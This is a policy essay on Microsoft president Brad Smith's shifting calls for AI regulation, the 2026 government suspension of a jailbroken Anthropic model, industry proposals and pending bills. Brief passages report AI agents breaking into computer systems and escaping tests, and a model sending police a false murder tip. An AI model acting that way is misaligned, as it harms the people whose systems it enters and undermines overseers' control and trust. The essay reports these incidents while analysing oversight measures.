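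To win over those buyers, the rules would have to limit Washington's powers as well as describe them. They could require notice before a shutdown, give existing customers time to move, or exempt allied organisations that use a model for defence. The legal tool that Smith said the government lacked might also help. If officials could directly withdraw a dangerous model from everyone, they would not need an order that names foreigners, and they would have to justify each withdrawal to American customers too. But that power would also make a worldwide shutdown easier to order. Carney told reporters that "it is never a good idea to have one option", and better American rules would not give Canada another, so his objection would remain.

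## What rules Microsoft has asked for since 2023

Along with his complaints, Smith told Fortune that he wanted frontier models assessed before release, more tools for the government, and an approach that was sufficient but not heavy-handed.

These aims were too general to draft a bill from. Smith did not tell Nolan which agency should assess the models, what standard they would have to meet, how long the agency could take or where a developer could appeal. The missing tools could include the power to order recalls, the power to fine developers that hide flaws, or just more testers. "Heavy-handed" is also vague. OpenAI, for example, objected even to the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6.

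Smith was somewhat vague, as is natural in a short conference interview, saying only that he hoped to "move the conversation in that direction". He had not set out the details elsewhere either. Microsoft's policy blog lists a dozen posts under his name from September 2025 to the day of the interview, on subjects such as data centres, jobs and investments abroad, but none has a title about rules for frontier models.

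### The 2023 blueprint

Microsoft was far more specific in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* with five recommendations to governments. Smith argued at the time that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone", MeriTalk reported.

The most ambitious recommendation was a new government agency that would license the most capable models. Microsoft thought existing regulators could deal with ordinary uses of AI, such as a bank's software for approving loans. But a developer of a very powerful model would have to tell the government in advance about large training runs, check for dangerous abilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. The data centres that ran such models, including Microsoft's own, would also need licences. Google's policy paper of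 the same week did not call for a new agency, according to Fortune (2023).

Microsoft also borrowed the "know your customer" rule from banking, which requires banks to check who their clients are. In June 2026, Anthropic would have learned from such checks which companies held accounts, but not the nationality of everyone who used the model through those accounts.

Microsoft also recommended "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on 5-Point Blueprint for Public Governance of AI*. Under its plan, the government would define which systems were risky enough to need them, such as those that run an electricity grid. Developers would then add a way to stop or slow these systems, and operators would test it regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, which would have a second brake in case the first failed.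 In Brussels that June, Smith told Pitchers (2023) that there should be brakes "at multiple layers".

The European version of the plan, Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), put more weight on pending laws. It supported testing before deployment and described the EU's AI Act, then a draft, as an important benchmark.

In September 2023 Smith told a Senate subcommittee that a proposal to license AI developers "strikes a sensible balance", though he added that many important details remained (Smith, 2023). Two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for testing models before deployment and reporting harmful incidents. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023),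 the same testimony on the company's site, also backed replacing Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

The blueprint and the testimony said who should decide, and they made a licence conditional on a test. They gave less detail on how good the result had to be, how quickly the agency had to rule, and how a developer could challenge a refusal. So even at its most detailed, Microsoft's plan lacked some of what a company would need to plan a launch.

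### From licences to costs and benefits

Microsoft's emphasis had changed by November 1, 2024, when it published *AI for startups*, a joint post by Nadella, Smith and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The venture capital firm had campaigned that year against a California bill on frontier models. The four argued that governments should regulate AI only when the benefits outweigh the costs, including the burden of bureaucracy on young companies. They wanted the law to focus on people who misuse AI.

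A cost-benefit test does not rule out licensing, because someone could believe that licensing a handful of very powerful models would pass it. But a licence for developing a model regulates the technology before anyone has misused it. In the post, Microsoft therefore moved away from the blueprint without formally withdrawing it. The post was also a joint statement with an investor that disliked such rules, so it probably shows what Microsoft was willing to sign more than what it would have written alone.

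Smith next gave major testimony in May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China. He asked for faster permits for energy and data centre projects, training for skilled workers, money for research and better access to government data. Among regulations, he was most concerned about the AI Diffusion Rule, and he opposed its limits on chip exports to second-tier countries. He did not ask the committee for a new agency or for licences, though he had endorsed both in testimony to another Senate panel 20 months earlier.

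The omission was partly due to the subject of the hearing, but probably more to politics. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and a request for a federal AI licence had little chance of success.

At a summit in India in February 2026, Smith said that AI companies do not need laws to do the right thing, and that they know what it is while governments debate legislation, according to Hersey (2026). This is his hardest remark to reconcile with the blueprint, and it sounds like the opposite of his 2023 warning about leaving guardrails to technology companies.

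But the remark concerned child safety and the future of work, not the release of frontier models. Smith could also have meant that companies should act without waiting for a law, while still wanting one. Only days before, in Munich, he had called for shared principles, independent assessments and "real accountability", according to a summary by GZERO Media (2026). The February remark is therefore weak evidence that he had changed his mind about frontier models. It does show that he was comfortable that winter telling governments that companies could manage some serious risks without them.

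### What Smith proposed in October 2026

On October 11 the BBC released a podcast interview in which Smith complained that milk and washing machines face more safety rules than AI. He had used the milk comparison before, including in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024). According to Windows Central, he told another interviewer that shoppers trust milk because regulation provides a "safety floor". The BBC interview also included a new list of three measures, which he repeated to reporters in Dublin on October 13.

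The first was an emergency brake. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes a brake for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. It would sit both with the companies that run the models and in the cloud infrastructure underneath. This is close to the 2023 version, which also had two layers. In Dublin, however, Smith spoke of a brake that users could activate, according to Sigmalive's *Πρόεδρος Microsoft* (2026). That would be a useful safety feature for a hospital, for example, which could stop its own AI agent. A brake in the cloud infrastructure would give the cloud company a great deal of power over its customers, because it could stop all of their agents. Smith did not explain who could make the company use that power or forbid it to.

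The second measure was a legal duty to write incident reports and tell the victims when an AI agent "breaks loose" and gets into someone's computer systems. Smith modelled this on laws that require companies to warn people when their data has been stolen. He had reason to ask, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) notes. One of Anthropic's models had also sent the police a false tip about a murder.

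Smith called the third measure, evaluation of frontier models before release, the biggest and most important. Reports differ on the main point, which is how much power the evaluators would have. Geo News' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026) says independent evaluators would "vet" new developments. Woollacott (2026), in *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*, says independent government bodies would evaluate them. Constantin goes furthest, describing government evaluators who might "sign off" models. If evaluators only publish a score, the developer still decides whether to release the model, but a required sign-off would let them stop a launch and would in effect be a licence.

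Smith's comparisons do not settle the matter, because the products he chose come under quite different systems:

- **Washing machines.** In the EU, a manufacturer can usually declare for itself that a machine meets the safety standards.
- **Milk.** Inspectors check the dairy and its equipment, but nobody approves each carton.
- **Passenger aircraft.** A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design.

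Smith mentioned the inspection and certification of aircraft when explaining the third measure, so the strictest reading of it may be right. On that reading, he was asking for much more than in the July interview, when he asked only that someone assess the models.

He also thought Britain should lead on the rules, because its AI Security Institute had the best technical ability in the world to test models and because Washington views London more favourably than Brussels. But the institute is a strange template for compulsory sign-off, because it gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements with the companies. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said only that the government would consider regulating advanced models if this system proved insufficient.

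Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. Smith mentioned this when he interviewed Sunak on his podcast in 2026. The connection is relevant to Smith's praise of the institute but does not make that praise wrong, and the institute's testers had worked on Fable 5 before launch.

Smith told the BBC that voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough. That was a clear change of emphasis from February, though he again gave no details in writing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* page lists no posts from the following two weeks with titles about the three measures.

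### The draft code of conduct and the Paris Call

In September 2026, Microsoft published draft rules for itself, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must let people shut it down, and it must leave a task unfinished if the only way to finish is to get around a rule. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training but planned to apply a revised version from 2027.

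The code complements the emergency brake, which works less well if an agent tries to avoid it. But the code applies only to Microsoft's own models, and Azure customers also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft also wrote the code, can change it, and would itself judge whether its models comply. The code is a useful commitment, but it is the kind of voluntary rule that Smith called inadequate a few weeks later.

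On November 9 Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with nine other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six countries, including France and Canada. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test their models "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

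The Paris Call includes weaker versions of two of Smith's three October measures. Its alerts resemble his incident reports but go to other signatories rather than to the victim, and its outside tests resemble his evaluations but don't require a sign-off. Smith had called pledges a good step but insufficient one month earlier, so signing one was consistent with his position. The text would not have helped in June, because the government that acted against Fable 5 is not a party to it, and the phrase "where appropriate" could let a developer decide that no test is needed.

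### Which demands lasted

| Demand | 2023 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before release | Yes, as a condition of a licence | Yes, by an unnamed assessor | Yes, by independent government evaluators |
| Licence for the most capable models | Yes | Not mentioned | Perhaps, if "sign-off" means a power to refuse |
| New US agency | Yes | Not mentioned | Not among the three measures |
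| Emergency brake | Yes, for critical infrastructure | Not mentioned | Yes, for critical infrastructure and autonomous devices |
| Incident reports | Part of the Senate framework that Smith endorsed | Not mentioned | Yes, as a legal duty |

Microsoft has asked most consistently for testing before release, and it has accepted some testing of its own models. In May 2026 Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, announced work on evaluation with the American and British testing institutes. Microsoft has also kept proposing the brake in recognisable form, though Smith did not mention it in July.

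Microsoft called prominently for licensing in 2023, left it out of the 2024 post and the 2025 testimony, and may have revived it under another name in October 2026. Microsoft has not revived its proposal for a new agency. One reason may be that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart, which did not exist in May 2023, now test models, so a company that wants expert testers no longer has to ask Congress to create them. But these bodies do not license models, so they replace only half of what Microsoft had proposed.

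Smith seems to press for regulation when governments are already inclined to act and to drop the subject when they are not. In 2023 senators from both parties were discussing licences and inviting technology executives to comment. By 2025 the White House wanted fewer rules, and Smith talked about electricity and exports. In 2026 the government restricted two of Microsoft's partners without a published standard, agents escaped from tests, and Smith asked for binding rules again.

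One can see this as realism, because a company gains little by lobbying for a law that no one in power wants. A less generous view is that Microsoft loses nothing by supporting a law that is coming anyway, and its support lets it help write the text. The record fits both views. The long silence on licensing counts against conviction as a motive, since a company that believed in 2023 that the public needed this protection had no obvious safety reason to stop saying so while the models were getting stronger.

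Smith's scorn in June for a global treaty to slow AI down is easier to reconcile with his call in October for global safety rules if those rules are seen as similar to aircraft certification, which takes time but isn't meant to slow aviation down. Compulsory sign-off would still delay some launches, and Smith has not said how much delay he would accept.

### The October proposals applied to Fable 5

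Suppose all three measures had been law at the start of June 2026 in their strongest form, with evaluators who could refuse to approve a model.

Under the proposals, government evaluators would have had to decide before the June 9 launch whether Anthropic could sell Fable 5. They would have used much the same tests that the American and British governments actually ran. Fable 5 would probably have passed, since by Anthropic's account the American testers thought well of its safeguards, and nobody had yet reported the jailbreak. The proposals include no time limit for this decision and no way to appeal it. They also do not specify what would happen if the British evaluators approved a model and the American ones refused.

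Approval would have improved Anthropic's position, because officials who wanted the model withdrawn three days later would have had to explain what their own evaluators had missed. But a test can show only that nobody has found a serious jailbreak yet. If Anthropic is right that no model can resist every jailbreak, someone was likely to find one after the launch, and the law would have needed a rule for that.

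Incident reports would not have provided it. The duty Smith proposed applies when an agent breaks into a system and there is a victim to notify. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in a product, and no one has identified a victim. A broader law could also require developers to report serious jailbreaks, which would have given officials a written description from Anthropic instead of a phone call from Amazon. But that report might have come too late. The EU's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, and a similar deadline, counted from Amazon's warning, would not yet have passed when the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

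Smith described the emergency brake as a safeguard for AI that controls devices or infrastructure, whereas most people were using Fable 5 for ordinary work such as writing code. The brake still seems more relevant to the afternoon of June 12, when officials wanted Fable 5 off at once, but Anthropic already had a way to turn the model off and used it that evening. The company disputed whether it should turn the model off, and the October proposals do not give anyone the authority to order a company to use its brake.

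If the law had put a brake in the cloud for general-purpose models, Amazon could have stopped Fable 5 on AWS without Anthropic's agreement, and Microsoft could have done the same in Foundry. This might have contained a real danger quickly. But it would also have let a cloud company cut off a supplier's product while selling competing models of its own, so the developer would want a right to an independent review of the decision.

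With the developer refusing and no official able to compel it, the government would have had to rely on an export control, as it did in June. The strongest version of sign-off could avoid this if evaluators could also suspend their approval, but reports of Smith's proposals do not mention such a power.

American aviation law offers a possible model for the missing part. Under 49 U.S.C. § 44709, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60 days. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had an independent ruling on the urgency of the jailbreak by June 19. No court had ruled by the time the controls ended on June 30.

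Such a system would have required both sides to show the board their evidence, which neither the letter nor the phone calls did. It might not have saved Fable 5, because the board could have agreed with the officials. The board would also have needed people who understood jailbreaks.

The last decision was when to let the model return. Under the October proposals, evaluators would presumably have tested Anthropic's new classifier. Government testers did test it, but Lutnick made the final decision. If an evaluator had published criteria for a retest, Anthropic's customers would have known what had to happen before they got the model back.

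### Which of the July complaints would remain

The October measures would do most to fill the gaps in the rules, because compulsory evaluation would give the government the power over domestic sales that it lacked in June. But without the power to recall a model, the government's control would end at launch, and the dispute over Fable 5 began after its launch.

Smith's three measures barely address his complaint about hidden rules. They don't include publishing the White House framework, and independent evaluators could apply a secret standard just as the NSA does. In Dublin he said the public had to have confidence in the standards, which is difficult if people can't read them. He could have made publication a fourth measure, but by then officials had briefed Microsoft on the framework.

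Compulsory sign-off would make it easier for companies to plan only if the law included deadlines. A developer could no longer go ahead when the order's 30 days ended and would have to wait for an answer. An evaluator with a long queue and no deadline could delay a model far longer than officials delayed GPT-5.6. Businesses would then be unable to plan under the rule Smith had asked for, the same problem he complained they have without rules.

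Common standards would help foreign customers somewhat. If Britain and the United States accepted each other's tests, a buyer in London would know that its own country's experts had examined the model. But the Commerce Department would keep its export powers, and a pass from the British institute would not stop it from sending another letter like Lutnick's in June. The October measures do not provide the "technology assurance" that Smith asked for in July.

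## How AI companies, officials and critics responded

No named official or rival company appears to have answered Smith directly. Nolan quoted no response from the White House, the Commerce Department, Anthropic or OpenAI, and no later public reply has come to light. Marc Benioff of Salesforce spoke a few hours before the interview, so he was not replying to Smith.

Many people took positions on the question Smith had raised about whether the government should be able to hold back a frontier model and under what rules. They were mostly arguing with one another rather than with Microsoft. Their statements show how many others shared his complaint, but not what they thought of his proposals.

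### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in June

Anthropic wanted tougher rules before the government acted against it. On June 10, two days before the directive, Amodei published an essay arguing that Executive Order 14409 should make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The order's review covers only hacking ability, but Amodei also wanted tests for biological weapons, loss of control over a model and automated AI research. He thought the government might need stronger powers later.

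Anthropic kept its position after it had to suspend access to its two models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not follow those principles. It also predicted that new releases would more or less stop across the industry if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

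Smith and Anthropic disagreed about whether the government was right to act against Fable 5, but both thought it had acted under bad rules. Their agreement makes the complaint about the rules more convincing than if it had come only from the company that lost its product. But the two are not independent, since Microsoft sells Anthropic's models and owns part of the company. Anthropic also went further than Smith did in July by saying explicitly that officials should be able to stop a launch. Smith spoke only of assessment and of tools the government lacked. Anthropic's condition about technical facts would have helped the company in June, when its own tests supported its position.

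OpenAI's complaint was narrower than Smith's or Anthropic's. In the post where he called the restricted preview "bad news", Altman promised to reach general availability "as fast as we can", and the company asked in its announcement for a repeatable process. Officials could meet that request with a confidential framework, without an act of Congress, but this would not satisfy Smith or Anthropic.

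### Amodei's November plan and the other companies

The companies' demands grew over the autumn. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman agreed within hours. At the end of that month, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that several of the labs spoke out within hours of each other on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT.

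Amodei's response was the only one that resembled a bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements. Parekh (2026), a Goldman Sachs veteran, explains most of them in more detail in the newsletter post *AI*.

| Element | What the law would require | Closest request from Smith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment of each frontier model from the start of training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | A legal duty to report incidents (October) |
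| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or by private testers they license, with a power to block a release or a training run | Assessment before release (July), perhaps with a required sign-off (October) |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each lab, with access like an employee's, who check that safety practices work as described | Nothing similar |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build the next one | Nothing similar |
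| Pacing | An agency that blocks models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards | Nothing similar |

Parekh points out that the power to block training, combined with the pacing rule, comes close to a "license to train". An agency could stop a company from making a model even if there were no immediate danger. By contrast, Smith's requests in 2026 all concerned models that were about to go on sale or were already in use.

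Amodei and Smith agree most closely on how officials should make decisions. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to keep the government from making arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had been subject to a secret decision five months earlier, and a written process would protect its future models as well as the public.

Amodei's proposal would do less than Smith might like to help businesses plan. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could add stricter rules. He also argues that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued, according to passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer could therefore pass every federal test and still break a state's law or lose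 a lawsuit, an uncertainty Amodei accepts for the sake of safety.

There is some evidence that he means it. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day version of the speed limit. The company's record on state laws is less consistent. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was unsure it was better than passing nothing.

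On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The proposal is more ambitious than anything Smith has proposed, but Parekh notes that OpenAI didn't specify a role for the government or a means of enforcement. Without a regulator there would be no official rules to publish, so the proposal doesn't address Smith's complaint.

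Google's position is more general. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance. VandeHei and Allen's round-up does not include Meta. Meta attended the August 4 White House briefing, where the companies present reportedly agreed to the framework, but that does not show whether Meta thinks the public should see it.

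The round-up does include one of Smith's colleagues, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. He said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". Suleyman evidently wants rules too, though his remark is even less specific than Smith's.

### The administration's case for discretion

Officials have defended their approach piecemeal, and never in response to Smith. Taken together, their statements make a better case for it than his phrase "regulation without transparent or complete rules" suggests.

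One argument for acting by executive order is speed, because officials can't wait for legislation when they believe that a model on public sale can be turned into a weapon. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the president signed an order in response on June 2. Congress could not have passed a law in that time. A law written a year earlier might have set tests for the wrong abilities, since it was the models' hacking ability that alarmed officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also described politics as slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

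Secrecy about hacking ability is also easier to defend than secrecy in general. A published benchmark would help attackers, and a company could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much safer. Cynical developers could then avoid a review that honest ones would still go through.

Officials can also argue that discretion burdens companies less than a licensing law would, because under such a law every model above the threshold would have to wait for approval, including those that worried nobody. The administration restricted two companies' models in June, and the public had access to both within three weeks. It had also considered a stricter approach in May, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that new models might need approval, as drugs do from the Food and Drug Administration. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles,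 had to reassure the industry publicly, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, which cites Politico.

These are serious arguments, but each supports less secrecy than the administration has practised. The need for speed is a reason to let officials act before a hearing, but not to keep their grounds secret once the model is off the market. The danger of helping attackers justifies a classified benchmark, but an attacker learns nothing useful from a deadline or an appeals procedure. The argument about licensing works only if developers are free to launch against officials' wishes, which critics deny.

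David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should keep AI companies careful, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A company that sold a dangerous model would have to compensate the people it harmed. Sacks also said it was up to developers to make their technology safe, and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, likewise said on television that safety was the companies' responsibility, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*.

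Liability spares a small company forms, auditors and a waiting period. But it applies only after damage is done, and the government did not wait for damage in June. Nobody could have sued over the Fable 5 jailbreak, because it had no known victim. If liability were enough, officials would have had no reason to send the letter that Sacks defended. Amodei says the country needs regulation as well as liability.

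Sacks also told the labs to slow down if they wanted to and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", a remark Saunders quotes from the Washington Post. He was right that any company can slow down by itself, but it may not be able to launch a model that officials object to, as Anthropic had found out in June.

### The argument that the government already licenses models

Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, concluded that the voluntary review was a licensing system in practice. The first favours technological progress and is wary of regulation, while the second would like Congress to regulate frontier models.

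The Foundation for American Innovation published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on June 26, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. The post cites a prediction from earlier in the month that the executive order would create an involuntary system of approval, and presents the shutdown of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. Its main complaint is that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". In the post, "nobody" includes the administration itself, which did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

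If that was true, the gaps in the rules mattered more than the secrecy. The claim has been harder to assess since the White House finished its framework in August. People briefed on the document described vague definitions, which suggests that the problem had not entirely gone away.

In an August article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argued that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner argued that companies comply because they remember June 12, when the government took a product made by OpenAI's rival off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI "voluntarily" agreed to a restricted launch. Conner calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

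The two cases from June support this argument in different ways. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale without any known approval, and officials let it do so until they learned of the jailbreak, which was closer to a product recall than a refused licence. GPT-5.6 supports the argument better, because OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for a "green light". The argument depends on both cases, because the recall created the threat that OpenAI was responding to with its preview. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security said in July that developers now knew about his bureau's "tools", which strengthens the connection.

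OpenAI had its own reasons for caution and might have limited the preview to some extent anyway, which weakens the argument somewhat. The threat is also weaker than it looks, because if most lawyers who have written about the directive are right, a developer that challenged a similar order in court would have a good chance of winning. The system works like a licence only as long as companies prefer cooperating to suing, and a company that expects officials to review its next model has a strong reason to cooperate.

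The foundation's post is about developers who cannot find out what is expected of them, while Conner is more afraid of what a president could do with the power. In Conner's hypothetical cases, officials might hold back one company's model but approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Conner concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

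His remedy is close to Smith's. Conner thinks Congress may have to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These guardrails would apply whatever legal authority officials used, including export controls. Smith, by contrast, asked in July for more tools and said little about limits on them, apart from urging the government not to be heavy-handed. If the government already has a licensing power in practice, limits are more urgent than new tools.

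### Regulatory capture and how far it applies to Microsoft

The opposing worry is that formal rules would protect the companies already ahead. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab's only product is one family of models. He thought the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building. He does not appear to have discussed Smith's proposals.

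Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of AI companies' role in shaping it. Noah (2026) argued in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was foolish to think no regulation was needed, but that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The same caution would apply to Microsoft.

The argument against Microsoft holds only if compliance costs a small company about as much as a large one, the rules apply to small companies, Microsoft has influence over their content, and it gains more from weaker competition than it loses by complying.

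The point about cost is the easiest to accept, because a company with an annual profit of more than $130 billion could easily afford an audit that could ruin a startup. But Sacks described the company best placed to pay as a lab with a single model family, and Microsoft has announced more than a dozen models of its own. If the law required a separate test for each model, Microsoft would have to pay for every one.

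Whether rules would reach small companies depends on the threshold the law sets. In October Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion basic arithmetic steps) as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, because as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies start using amounts that only the leaders could once afford.

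Smith has talked about frontier models without proposing a threshold, so it is unclear whether his rules would have this defect. Microsoft has a reason to avoid it, because businesses use Microsoft Foundry to build the kind of custom models that Sacks wants to protect, and Microsoft would lose customers if a rule made those models expensive. The company's 2023 proposal to license the data centres that run powerful models is easier to criticise, since a small cloud company would have needed the same licence as Azure and would have had less money to get it.

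Exempting small models completely would not be safe either. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

Microsoft has had influence without public rules. It helps draft the industry's severity scale for jailbreaks, works with the American and British testing institutes, and attended the August briefing. When a federal agency makes a rule in the usual way, it has to publish a draft and consider comments, so a startup can object to a clause written for Microsoft's benefit.

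The last condition, that Microsoft gains more than it loses, is uncertain. A law that kept a new developer out of the market would protect Microsoft's own models from a competitor. It would also deprive the company of a product it could have sold through Azure and make it more dependent on its existing suppliers. Which effect is larger would depend on the developer.

The capture objection has some force against Microsoft, but it applies to only half of what Smith asked for. New duties can be too expensive for small companies, and "complete" rules would probably include new duties. Publishing the criteria officials already use would cost a startup nothing, and the startup would learn what the companies at the August briefing already know. For this reason, the coalition made the capture charge against the secret framework in its September letter. Its case needs fewer assumptions than Sacks's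 because it does not depend on predictions about costs or thresholds.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Three proposals from the summer of 2026 are relevant to the dispute. Smith's complaint suggests judging them by whether they would make public the criteria for holding back a model, limit how long officials can take and let a developer go to court.

The earliest proposal came out on June 4, before the action against Anthropic. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the 269-page draft,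 called the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies affected. Microsoft is not on that list, although it also builds models. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

A freeze on state laws would have helped companies plan by letting them follow one set of rules instead of several. But it would also have removed existing protections in exchange for audits that can't block a release, so the Democrats' reaction is easy to understand. Amodei's floor would make nearly the opposite trade.

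On July 23, two weeks after Smith's interview, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a shorter bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive system for overseeing frontier AI.

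The sponsors' summary, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists duties that increase with the developer's size. They include publishing descriptions of models, managing risks, undergoing independent audits and reporting serious incidents. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", which is close to what Smith wanted. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

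These duties would be public, so developers could read what the law required of them, which would be an improvement on the framework. But the duties apply to companies, and Smith complained mainly about how officials behave. An audit or an incident report does not stop a launch, and a company that had met every listed duty could still receive a letter like the one of June 12. It is unclear from the summary whether the bill sets deadlines for officials or lets developers go to court.

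Even less is clear about the AI Kill Switch Act. Conner cites both it and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to address some of the problems he describes, but he does not say which of his guardrails either bill contains. The Kill Switch Act's title suggests a power to shut down a model. That power could be the tool Smith said was missing, but whether it would also address his complaint about rules depends on the criteria, notice and review that come with it.

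The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test each frontier model before release but not let it block the release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could launch anyway. Companies could plan around such a rule, but the institute pointed out that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staff and equipment. It also thought that, with about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster than a new industry of private ones, which counts against the FRONTIER Act's reliance on independent auditors. Longer deadlines or more testers would make the rule stricter, though in practice Congress would have to fund the testers.

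None of these proposals had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Speaker Johnson had instead scheduled a vote that week on a bill about AI companies' electricity costs. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

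Democrats won both chambers in November, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects many members to want heavy regulation and hopes the threat of a veto will produce something lighter. If that happens, a law like the FRONTIER Act, with its audits and reports, has a better chance than Amodei's plan. Limits on the president's discretion may be the hardest part to pass, because he would have to sign them.
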